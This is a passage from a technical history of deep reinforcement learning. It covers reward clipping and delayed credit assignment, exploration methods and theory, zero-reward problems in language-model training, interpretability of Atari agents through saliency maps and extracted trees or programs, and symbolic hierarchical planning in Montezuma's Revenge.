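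### What clipping does to a large reward

Clipping makes the key and the door in the first room worth the same, which does little harm because the explorer needs the key to open a door. Clipping can do harm when the agent has to choose between rewards. Suppose a 100-point prize is 50 steps away, a 300-point prize in another direction is 100 steps away, and there is time for only one. With the real scores and γ = 0.99, the larger prize is worth 110 now and the smaller one 61. After clipping, the larger one is worth 0.37 and the smaller one 0.61, so even an agent with perfect Q-values would choose the smaller prize. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoided this in their Atari experiments by dividing rewards by the largest one so far, which preserves the ratios between them.

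### Skiing, where the penalty is late but easy to find

In the Atari game Skiing, the player steers a skier downhill through gates. The score is the time taken, so each step on the slope brings a small negative reward. The game adds the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. An agent encounters this penalty just by reaching the bottom, but it has difficulty working out which of several hundred earlier decisions caused it.

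A deep Q-network's settings make it almost impossible to learn from a penalty for missed gates that comes only at the end of a ski run. If a run lasts 40 seconds, the agent makes 600 decisions, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, only 0.2% of the final penalty counts toward the return from the first decision. Clipping also reduces the penalty to −1 however many gates the skier missed, making it no worse than one ordinary step on which the clock advances. The return that the network learns to maximize therefore hardly depends on the gates, and the best policy for that return is to get down quickly and ignore them.

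Of the four Atari games on which all earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had failed, Puigdomènech and colleagues describe Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall as needing extensive exploration, and Skiing and Solaris as problems of long-term credit assignment.

RUDDER addresses the second kind of problem, credit assignment. It trains a recurrent network, which processes a game step by step and can store information from earlier steps, to predict the final return. Whenever an event changes the prediction, RUDDER immediately gives the agent a reward equal to the change. In Bowling, for example, the points come late, but RUDDER moves the reward to the moments when the player steers the ball towards the pins. The total reward for the game stays the same, and so do the best policies.

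Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks. In one, an agent on a grid can defuse a time bomb and then run away, which earns 1,000 points half the time, but only at the end. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away brings a small reward, so the agent has to learn that the late reward outweighs the immediate ones. RUDDER learned faster than the standard methods at every delay tested, and its lead over ordinary Q-learning with similar aids grew exponentially with the delay.

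Adding RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts the policy directly, gave a higher final score than PPO alone on 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one on 23. The gains were clearest on four games chosen for their delayed rewards: Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest. Montezuma's Revenge was left out of that group because it depends more on extensive exploration. RUDDER can only redistribute a reward that the agent, or a human demonstrator, has already obtained.

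### Why the network can learn Freeway

A deep Q-network can sometimes learn even when rewards are rare. In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy ten-lane road and scores a point each time it reaches the other side. Random play scores 0 because steps up and down largely cancel out. In the 2015 experiment, the network averaged 30.3 points, slightly more than the human tester's 29.6.

In Freeway, the chicken crosses the road by going up at almost every step, and a collision only pushes it back. A network that rates "up" slightly above the other actions on most screens will therefore cross the road even if it has never scored. It can come to rate "up" highest by chance, because its values start out random and one update can shift them on many screens together. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, repeating one action won't get the explorer to the key, because the route goes down,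 right, down, left and up, with well-timed jumps in between.

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) tested exploration on two versions of a chain, a row of states in which the agent has to choose correctly at every step to reach the reward at the end. In the usual version, the same action is correct in every state, and epsilon-greedy exploration solved it. The other version was clearly harder because the correct action varied at random from state to state, so a network could no longer solve it by applying a preference for one action to every state.

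Many other Atari games are easy to explore because the agent gets small rewards along the way. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) suggests this may be why occasional random actions work so well in these games, since a small reward always indicates part of a good strategy. The paper adds that random actions would be hopeless if a game gave a small reward for dying.

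### Exploring with one plan for a whole game

Osband and colleagues call epsilon-greedy a form of dithering. The agent decides separately at each step whether to act at random, so it rarely follows an unusual course for long. They contrast this with deep exploration, in which the agent commits to several steps that bring neither reward nor information by themselves, because they lead to a state that might provide one or the other.

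Osband and colleagues tested the idea on chains of N states. The agent starts near the left end and can either collect a small reward close by or walk to the right end for a much larger one. Each game lasts N + 9 steps. An earlier analysis by members of the same group had shown that any agent without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2ᴺ⁻¹¹ games, on average, to learn the best policy. The 99 comes from the definition of success, which requires 100 games with the best possible return. The bound is 611 games for 20 states and more than 524,000 for 30. From 22 states onwards, it exceeds the experiment's limit of 2,000 games.

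Bootstrapped DQN has several sets of outputs, called heads, on top of a shared network. Each head starts with different random weights and learns from its own targets, so the heads give different value estimates for actions that the agent has seldom tried. The agent picks one head at random at the start of a game and follows it until the end. If that head wrongly predicts a reward to the right, the agent walks right for the whole game and tests the prediction.

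Only this agent performed well on long chains. A version that had the same heads but picked a new one at every step did not, even though it had just as much information about its uncertainty. The advantage therefore came from using one head for a whole game.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) again used chains of length N, where exploring through random actions takes at least 2ᴺ games. A group of networks with built-in random disagreement did much better on these chains than even an agent that received a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, based on exact visit counts.

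The gain on Atari was smaller. Across 49 games, Osband and colleagues found that bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than an ordinary deep Q-network, but its best scores were roughly the same. Dithering can take exponentially long in problems like the chains, but most Atari games have enough small rewards that it doesn't.

### When epsilon-greedy exploration is enough

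Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, set out to say exactly which tasks suit such simple exploration. Their answer depends on two things: how much better some other policy is than the agent's current one, and how often the agent's random actions lead it along that other policy's path. They combine these in a number called the myopic exploration gap. For a table it is:

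gap = the largest value of (V′ − V) / √c

V is the expected return of the current policy, and V′ is that of a better one. c is at least 1 and measures how poorly exploration covers the two policies. If c is 1,000, one of the policies takes some action in some state 1,000 times as often as the exploring agent does. The largest value is over all better policies, not just the best one, so an agent can make progress through small improvements close to what it already does, even if the best policy is very different.

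They prove that the number of games in which the agent relies on a poor policy is at most about 1/gap², multiplied by factors for the length and complexity of the task. They also construct tasks in which an epsilon-greedy agent needs a number of games proportional to 1/gap², so a better proof could not remove this dependence.

The paper's example is a grid on which an agent has exactly 13 moves to get from a start to a goal. In the first version, only the goal brings a reward. The gap for some poor policies is then ½(ε/A)^(13/2), where A is the number of actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, 1/gap² is about 2.7 × 10²¹. The second version has the same best policy but adds a small reward every B steps along the route. The agent now has to change at most B actions to improve, and for B = 2, 1/gap² drops to at most 1.1 million.

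In a third version, the breadcrumbs lead into the wrong corner. The agent quickly learns to follow them there, and is then as badly off as it would be without them. Frequent rewards therefore help only if they lead in the right direction. Montezuma's Revenge has no breadcrumbs between the first platform and the key. The 300 points for the nearest door can later mislead the agent, because the explorer must save two keys to finish the level.

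These guarantees do not apply to the deep Q-network. Dann and colleagues assume an agent that refits its Q-values to all its past experience after every game, finds the best possible fit each time, and uses formulas that can represent the true values. Their theory explains why small rewards along the way matter so much, but it does not predict a network's score on any particular game.

For *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan built complete tables for 155 tasks without randomness from common test suites. With these they could calculate the true Q-values and compare existing theoretical bounds with the performance of deep Q-networks and PPO. The bounds predicted performance poorly, and a simpler property predicted it better. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed when the action that is best if all later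 moves are random is also best if they are played well, and to fail when it is not.

The effective horizon measures this property. It is based on a program that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m games of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) that lets the program find the best policy reliably, where A is the number of available actions. The amount of play the program needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon rather than with the length of the game. In Breakout, random play often hits a brick, so a few random games are enough to tell some actions apart. With the illustrative odds of 1 in 3.2 million, the program would need millions of random games to reach the key even once from the first platform. With 18 actions, this adds about 5 to the effective horizon.

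This evidence is only a correlation across deterministic tasks, most of them shorter or simpler than a full Atari game. But it agrees with the main point of Dann and colleagues' theory, that learning depends on whether slightly random behaviour leads to outcomes that distinguish good actions from bad ones.

### Zero rewards in language-model training

The same problem arises in training large language models. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) call efficient exploration a major unsolved problem. They note that successes in training language models and robots often rely on rich feedback, such as expert demonstrations or human preferences. But when developers train a model to solve mathematics problems, the only reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

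A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

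If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. At a success rate of 1% the share is 92%, and at 0.1% it is over 99%. A language model has still learned from a great deal of human text, which gives it a large advantage over a new deep Q-network that starts out playing Atari games at random. If a solution takes 20 steps and the language model gets each one right 90% of the time, it reaches the correct answer in about 12% of its attempts.

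*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large open training system and measures the effect of removing uninformative groups of answers. The system discards every problem on which the model's answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. Adding this step to the system's other changes raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. The filter focuses training on problems the model sometimes solves, but it excludes those the model never solves from the update.

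In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Jatin Prakash and Anirudh Buvanesh trained a language model to find paths through a graph, using a version of the task so hard that the model never produced a correct answer at the start. They tried methods that add more frequent rewards, encourage varied answers or improve credit assignment, but none of them got training started. They then kept the learning algorithm the same and added easier versions of the task to the training data. The model learned from those first and eventually solved the hard version too.

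## 2016 to 2020, reading the trained networks and testing the readings

The weights of a deep Q-network that plays Breakout well don't show what it has learned. From 2015 onwards, some researchers tried to find out by mapping a trained network's internal numbers or disturbing its input, while others copied its behaviour into a decision tree or a short program that people could read.

### A map of the last hidden layer

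Mnih and colleagues made one such attempt in their 2015 article. They took screens from two hours of the network playing Space Invaders and 30 minutes of human play, ran the network on each screen, and recorded the outputs of the 512 units in its last hidden layer. This made each screen a point in 512 dimensions. They then plotted the points in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

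t-SNE first converts distances into shares. The share of point j among the neighbours of point i is:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum covers every point k other than i, and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of i reaches. If σᵢ is 1 and the other points are at distances of 1, 2 and 5, their shares are 82%, 18% and 0.0005%. The method then arranges the points on the page so that a similar calculation with their new distances gives similar shares. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* notes that the share of a widely separated point is almost infinitesimal. Moving the farthest point from 5 to 50 would therefore barely change the shares, so the gap between two distant clusters on the page means little.

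Nearness on the page is more informative, because neighbours usually have similar numbers in the last hidden layer. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of those numbers, so neighbours usually have similar Q-values too. Mnih and colleagues found that most neighbours also looked alike, but some looked different and had similar expected rewards. Those pairs are better evidence that the network had learned something about the game, because visual similarity can't explain why they are close together. Screens from human play formed much the same structure as screens from the network's own play, so the layer seems to work on situations that other players produce.

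However, the map doesn't show what neighbouring screens have in common. A person has to look at them and decide whether a cluster reflects, for example, the number of enemy ships, their height, or just a similar arrangement of pixels.

### Strategies read from the clusters

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) used the same kind of map to work out how deep Q-networks play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded 120,000 screens and the 512 numbers for each screen.

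Much of the work was manual. For each game, the researchers wrote code to extract features they expected to matter. In Breakout these included the positions of the ball and paddle, the number of missing bricks and whether there was a clear column through the wall. They coloured the map by one feature after another, clicked on points to see the screens behind them, and followed the agent's path from cluster to cluster. Their summary of the method lists manual analysis of the policy as the last step.

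In Breakout, the map showed a policy with two stages. The agent first dug a tunnel on the left side of the wall, and it stayed in the clusters for this stage until the tunnel was finished. It then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. The map also showed a weakness in the policy. The agent kept returning to screens with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them.

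The clusters don't fully support Zahavy and colleagues' conclusion that the network had discovered subtasks by itself. A deep Q-network chooses each action from the last four screens and can't remember having started a subtask. Any agent that reliably does one thing before another will produce groups of screens with orderly transitions between them, even if it has memorised its moves. One small cluster is stronger evidence that the network understood the game. A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel, and the network grouped those screens with screens of a finished tunnel and gave them the same high values, because the same thing was about to happen even though the wall looked different.

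In Seaquest, the network failed to learn about a delayed reward. The player commands a submarine, shoots enemies for immediate points and picks up divers, who bring points only when the submarine surfaces with six of them. Surfacing with at least one diver refills the oxygen, while surfacing with none loses a life. Screens with a diver on board formed their own clusters, so the network did distinguish them. But its values depended on the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and having a diver on board did not raise them. The agent never collected more than two divers. It had learned that a diver lets it refill its oxygen, which helps it soon afterward, but not that six divers bring a bonus.

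Such a reading can easily go wrong, as it did for Pacman. Screens with a bonus box, worth 100 points, formed a separate cluster with low values. In their submitted paper, Zahavy and colleagues took the low values as a sign that the network had not yet learned the right ones. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICML objected that a standard deep Q-network clips its rewards, so the box would be worth no more than an ordinary brick and a low value could be correct. In the extended version of the paper, Zahavy and colleagues attribute the low values to clipping.

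That version also automates part of the analysis. A program sorts the screens into 15 to 25 groups, tending to keep successive screens together, and counts how often the agent moves from one group to another. A person still has to work out what each group stands for. Zahavy and colleagues built this model from 100 games and tested it on 60 new ones. They set a game aside as soon as the agent's moves between groups looked more like those of its worst games than those of its best. The remaining games scored above the average for all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The agent played no better, but the groups evidently contain information about how a game will end.

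### Blurring the screen to find what matters

Zahavy and colleagues also drew saliency maps marking the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the network's value estimate. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found such maps hard to interpret, partly because these tiny changes often have no physical meaning. They instead blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much the network's output changed.

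They studied agents trained with A3C, a method newer than the deep Q-network. An A3C network has an actor, which gives each action a score that determines its probability, and a critic, which estimates the return. It also has a memory of earlier frames. The saliency S of a spot for the actor is:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here I is the current picture and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is highest at the chosen spot and fades out over several pixels, so I′ is the original picture with one blurred patch. The list u contains the actor's score for each action. Suppose three actions score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. Then S = ½ × (1² + 0.5² + 0²) = 0.625. The program repeats this calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 times for an 80-by-80-pixel picture, and colours the spots where S is high.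 For the critic, S is half the square of the change in the estimated return.

S does not measure which action became more likely, and it can be high even when the policy has not changed. For example, if blurring raised all three scores by 1, every action would keep its probability, but S would be 1.5.

Greydanus and colleagues used these maps to explain how strong agents play. In Pong, the actor's output depended mainly on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats the game's predictable computer opponent. In Breakout, the critic's map was almost blank until shortly before the agent began its tunnel. Within 20 frames the far left of the wall lit up, and it stayed lit for the next 70, which they described as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

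Greydanus and colleagues also built agents whose reasons they knew in advance. They added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of the screen that showed the move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents had random hints, so they had to use the game itself. After three million frames, both kinds scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly showed the difference, because those of the agents that had overfitted to the expert's hints lit up at the hint pixels.

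The maps helped non-experts too. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of an overfitted agent and a control agent playing Breakout, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 the overfitted one. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 the overfitted one. In both cases, 5 could not tell.

The hint experiment is a fair test because the experimenters knew the right answer, but it is an easy one because the cue was a fixed patch of the screen with no other purpose. Finding where the agent got its information was therefore enough to explain its behaviour. The accounts of Pong and Breakout also interpret why a region lit up, and nobody had an independent answer to check those interpretations against.

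Even an uncertain map can lead to a useful check. The agents played Ms. Pac-Man poorly, and the maps suggested that the agents were ignoring the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then looked at the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost brings a reward of zero, as losing a life does in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Moving the objects to test the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers tested their interpretations of saliency maps. They reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain the behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. None of the ten claims from Greydanus and colleagues or Zahavy and colleagues did.

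Some claims were impossible to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that one Seaquest map showed the network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would prove this wrong.

A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output. "Exploratory Not Explanatory" (2020) proposed that a claim based on such a map should name the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that follows. For example, someone might claim that the bricks in Breakout are highlighted because the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball there. If this is true, the map should still highlight the tunnel after someone moves it.

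Blurring can't test such a claim, because it changes the picture without changing the game. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that draw a normal screen after an experimenter moves the objects. They used A2C, a close relative of A3C, to train Breakout and Amidar agents with the convolutional design of the 2015 deep Q-network. For each altered game, they then drew three kinds of map, one using tiny pixel changes, one using blurring, and one made by covering whole objects with the background colour.

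In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues slid the pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel became dimmer on the saliency map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried the ball and paddle on the far left, but the map still didn't match the original. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, which is evidence against the agent having learned a general skill of aiming at tunnels. It may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one familiar place. They compared only the maps in this test, so it doesn't show where the agent would have sent the ball.

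Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. On its maps, the printed score was often as bright as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues tampered with the score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
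- They made it count down from 3,000.

All four changes lowered the agent's reward, usually because it died early, so the agent did depend on the printed score, as the maps suggested. But the score's brightness on the maps followed almost the same course in every version, however badly the agent played. On the maps that covered whole objects, the correlations between changes in reward and changes in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these four correlations statistically insignificant, although they report p-values below 0.001 for three of them. The relationship therefore seems real but weak, and the maps were a poor guide to how much the agent needed the score.

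In their last test, Atrey and colleagues studied Amidar's five enemies, which seemed to light up on the maps as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent link between distance and brightness. On the blur maps, all five enemies were slightly brighter when nearer (correlations from −0.19 to −0.32). But when the researchers moved the enemies, only one became slightly brighter on the blur maps when closer, and the other four showed no clear effect. Something other than distance probably explains most of the pattern an observer would notice.

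One agent for each of two games is too small a sample to estimate how many saliency claims are false. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. The work on hint-pixel agents fits this advice, since Greydanus and colleagues set up the experiment before they drew the maps.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

Instead of explaining a network, one can replace it with something readable that plays in the same way. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with decision trees. A decision tree asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ball is above a certain height. The answer leads to another question or to an action. Their method, VIPER, builds the tree in rounds:

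1. The network plays several games, and the program records its action in each state.
2. The program fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays the next games, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in every state the tree reaches.
4. The program adds these answers to its records and fits a new tree. After the last round, it keeps the tree that did best in testing.

This procedure comes from an older method, DAgger. The tree has to play for itself because one mistake can take it into situations that never come up in the network's own games. VIPER adds a weight that makes the tree concentrate on the states where a mistake would be costly:

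weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the action the network chooses, and the minimum is over all actions. In Mnih and colleagues' plot of Q-values in Pong, every action was worth about 0.7 while the ball was still approaching, so the weight would be close to 0. When the paddle had to move up to meet the ball, "down" fell to −0.9 while "up" stayed high, so the weight would be roughly 1.6. VIPER samples training records in proportion to these weights.

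Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the deep Q-network that Bastani and colleagues copied always scored 21. The trees needed the following numbers of nodes, counting both questions and final actions:

| Score in Pong | Smallest VIPER tree | Smallest DAgger tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The best VIPER tree matched the network's score exactly. But the network worked from pixels, while the tree received numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, that Bastani and colleagues had extracted from the screen separately. The tree copies the network's choice of moves but not its ability to recognise a ball.

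The size of the tree varies greatly with the task. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. Controlling the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, took 9,757 nodes, and that tree scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. They showed this on a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A 31-node tree played perfectly in all 50 test games, as the network had done. But using a theorem prover, they found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it. They fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, then proved that it never loses. They had no comparable way to find out whether the network had flaws of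 its own.

### Copying a driver into a short program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, copied a network into a program instead. The task was to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS using readings from 29 sensors. A person first writes a sketch that sets the program's general form but leaves the numbers and conditions blank. Their sketch allowed if-then rules that switch between simple controllers of a kind engineers have long used.

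The search for a program works much like DAgger. It starts from a program that roughly imitates the network and tries small variations, keeping the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. The new program then drives a lap, and the network supplies its own action for each situation the program encounters. These steps repeat until the reward no longer improves.

One of the programs they found controls the accelerator and uses only two of the 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise, on the simulator's scale. It then calculates:

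acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five shortfalls) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

"Speed" here means engine speed, and a shortfall is the target speed minus the engine speed at one step. A reader can see that the car accelerates harder when the engine is below its target speed and eases off when the engine speed is rising quickly, but can less easily see why 48.79 is a good value.

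The programs were slower than the network but steered much more smoothly. They took 61.6 seconds to lap the easier track, compared with the network's 54.3, and 2 minutes 39 seconds to lap the harder one, compared with 1 minute 50. Verma and colleagues also tested both on four tracks that neither had been trained on. The network crashed on all four, and the programs finished every one.

The program drives better than the network in some respects, but these successes make it a worse explanation of the network because it lacks whatever made the network crash on a new track. Verma and colleagues did not measure how well people understood the programs, and said that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment.

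### Whether a copy is faithful and readable

A similar score doesn't show that a copy chooses its actions the way the network does. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a row of states that has two rewards. The network moves left until it reaches a particular state, then moves down to collect the larger reward. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at that state, and gets nothing. Another copy always goes right, so it disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but it collects the other reward, which is less than one point smaller. If the larger reward is 30, this second copy scores more than 29.

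A faithful copy therefore has to do more than match the network's score and usually choose the same action. VIPER gives more weight to disagreements that could lose more reward, which is sensible if the copy will replace the network. If the copy is meant to explain the network, disagreements that lose no reward matter too, since they may reveal that the copy uses different information.

Readability is just as uncertain. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reader can always trace the questions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but nobody can work through a deep tree by hand. The 769-node tree for Pong has 384 questions. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not balance size and performance as well as possible. Results on small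 tasks are more encouraging. The simple programs in *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) swing up a pendulum almost as well as the policies they copy.

According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent interpretable methods for games played from pixels assume that a deep network will extract object positions, so part of the agent stays opaque.

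VIPER also needs a network that has already learned the task, as does Verma and colleagues' method. When Verma and colleagues searched for a program without using such a network, the program they found took more than twice as long as the network to complete a lap of the easier track. On the harder track, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could finish.

A tree that copied the 2015 network would be easier to read, but it would still score zero in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. It would reproduce action choices that have nothing to do with the key. VIPER's weights would not help, because they would all be close to zero for a network that has never received a reward.

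## 2016 to 2026, symbolic plans as a remedy for opacity and for long tasks

A readable copy of a trained network inherits the network's failures, so some researchers tried to make the agent readable from the start. They gave it symbols, names such as "key" or "left ladder" that a program can combine into statements and rules, and hoped these would also help with long tasks and rare rewards.

### One cure for several complaints

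In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) listed four faults of deep reinforcement learning. It needs very large amounts of data. A network that does well on one task often fails on a very similar one. The network reacts to the screen without planning or reasoning about causes, and people can rarely extract a chain of reasons for what it does. The paper proposed using explicit symbols to fix all four faults.

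They argue that a deep Q-network recognises that a new situation resembles an old one by gradually building up a statistical picture of the screens it meets. It therefore needs a great many examples, and what it learns about the paddle and ball in Pong doesn't help it with the paddle and ball in Breakout. A statement such as "there is a cross just above the player", by contrast, is true of many different screens, so a rule about it covers all of them. If the agent acts on the rule, the rule is also the reason for the action.

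Artificial intelligence researchers had used symbols for decades before this, with disappointing results. One obstacle was the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of linking a symbol to what it stands for in the world. Programmers usually wrote the symbols by hand, which left their meanings "parasitic on meanings in the heads of their designers". Garnelo and colleagues, who described the problem this way, wanted a neural network to learn the symbols from pixels and a second, symbolic part to choose the actions.

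They tested a prototype on a small game in which the player moves a plus sign around a board. The player loses a point for touching a circle and, in some versions, earns a point for touching a cross. A network trained on 5,000 random pictures picked out the objects and sorted them by shape. The program tracked each object from frame to frame and recorded its position relative to its neighbours. It kept a small Q-table for each pair of object types and chose a move by adding up the entries for everything near the player. If a cross directly above adds 1 to "up" and a circle on the left takes 1 from "left", the agent goes up, and anyone can trace the choice to those two entries.

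A random player would collect about as many crosses as circles. The share of crosses among the objects that each agent collected was roughly as follows:

| Training and test | Prototype | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Same fixed grid in both | 70% | 100% |
| Random positions in both | 70% | 50% |
| Trained on the grid, tested on random positions | 70% | 50% |

The prototype needed about 200 training rounds of 100 steps to learn the random version, while the deep Q-network still performed at chance after 1,000. This supports the claim that symbols reduce the data needed for learning and carry over to new arrangements. But 1,000 rounds contain only 0.2% as many steps as a standard Atari run, and Garnelo and colleagues thought the network might eventually learn the random version. On the fixed grid, the deep Q-network did better. The prototype ignores distant objects, so it can get stuck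 among circles.

The pictures showed three shapes on a plain background, which made them very easy to turn into symbols, but the researchers also had to set several thresholds by hand. The board was full of objects that each added or subtracted a point, so the experiment did not test rare rewards. For rare rewards, Garnelo and colleagues suggested adding a planner that searches for a route to the reward using rules the agent has learned.

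### Choosing an object before choosing an action

Kulkarni and colleagues tackled rare rewards directly. Their hierarchical deep Q-network (h-DQN) has two networks, one above the other. The upper one, the meta-controller, looks at the screen and picks an object as the goal, such as the lower right ladder. The lower one, the controller, receives the same screen with the goal marked on it and operates the joystick until the explorer gets there or the episode ends. A third component checks whether the explorer has arrived and, if so, gives the controller an intrinsic reward. The networks learn two different sets of values:

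controller: Q₁(s, a; g) = E[ r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′; g) ]

meta-controller: Q₂(s, g) = E[ F + γ max Q₂(s″, g′) ]

Here g is the goal and r is the intrinsic reward for one step. F is the number of points the game awards while the controller pursues g, and s″ is the screen when the controller stops.

The division helps with exploration because there are far fewer goals than sequences of joystick moves. If three of six goals, in the right order, lead to the key, an agent choosing goals at random has a 1 in 216 chance of getting it in three choices, provided the controller can reach each goal. The division also helps with credit assignment. With γ = 0.99, an ordinary deep Q-network discounts a reward 200 steps away to 13% of its value. If the same route consists of seven goals, the meta-controller discounts the final reward only six times, to 94% of its value.

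In the first room, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the controller on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps, then trained the controller and meta-controller together for another 2 million. By the end, the agent scored around 400 points a game, the most the room offers. It learned to reach nearby goals first, such as the middle ladder and the right door, and the key later. In a sample game, the meta-controller first chose the key, and the explorer died on the skull. The meta-controller then chose the lower right ladder, the key and the door, and the explorer reached all three.

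A smaller experiment separates rare rewards from opacity. It compares ordinary Q-learning with a two-level agent that uses goals, and both use tables instead of neural networks. Each agent moves along a row of six states and leaves at the left end. It earns 1 if it has first been to the far right and 0.01 if it has not, and each move to the right fails half the time. Ordinary Q-learning settled at 0.01, while the two-level agent averaged about 0.13. Ordinary Q-learning failed even though its table was readable, and using goals improved the reward without making the agent more readable.

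In Montezuma's Revenge, an observer can see which object the h-DQN agent is heading for, which a plain deep Q-network doesn't show. The reason for choosing that object is still hidden in the meta-controller's weights. Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom detector to identify the objects. They listed automatic object discovery, short-term memory and the ability to abandon a goal partway among the things the method still needed to handle the whole game.

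### A planner above the networks

*SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), short for symbolic deep reinforcement learning, replaces the upper network with a plan that people can read. A planner puts subtasks in order, a controller learns to carry out each one, and a meta-controller evaluates how well each is going.

The planner works from causal rules, which an expert writes in a formal language. Such a rule states that an action causes a certain result if certain conditions hold. Slightly simplified, the rule for picking up the key would be:

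go(key) causes has(key) if at(lower left ladder), not has(key)

For the first room, the expert knowledge covers six locations. A perception program checks such statements against the pixels, for example by testing whether the box around the explorer overlaps the box around the key. Pairs of symbolic states define the subtasks, of which there are 13:

| No. | From | To | Holding the key | Learned | In the final plan |
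|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle platform | Lower right ladder | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Lower right ladder | Lower left ladder | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Lower left ladder | Key | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Key | Lower left ladder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Lower left ladder | Lower right ladder | Either | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Lower right ladder | Middle platform | Either | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Middle platform | Right door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
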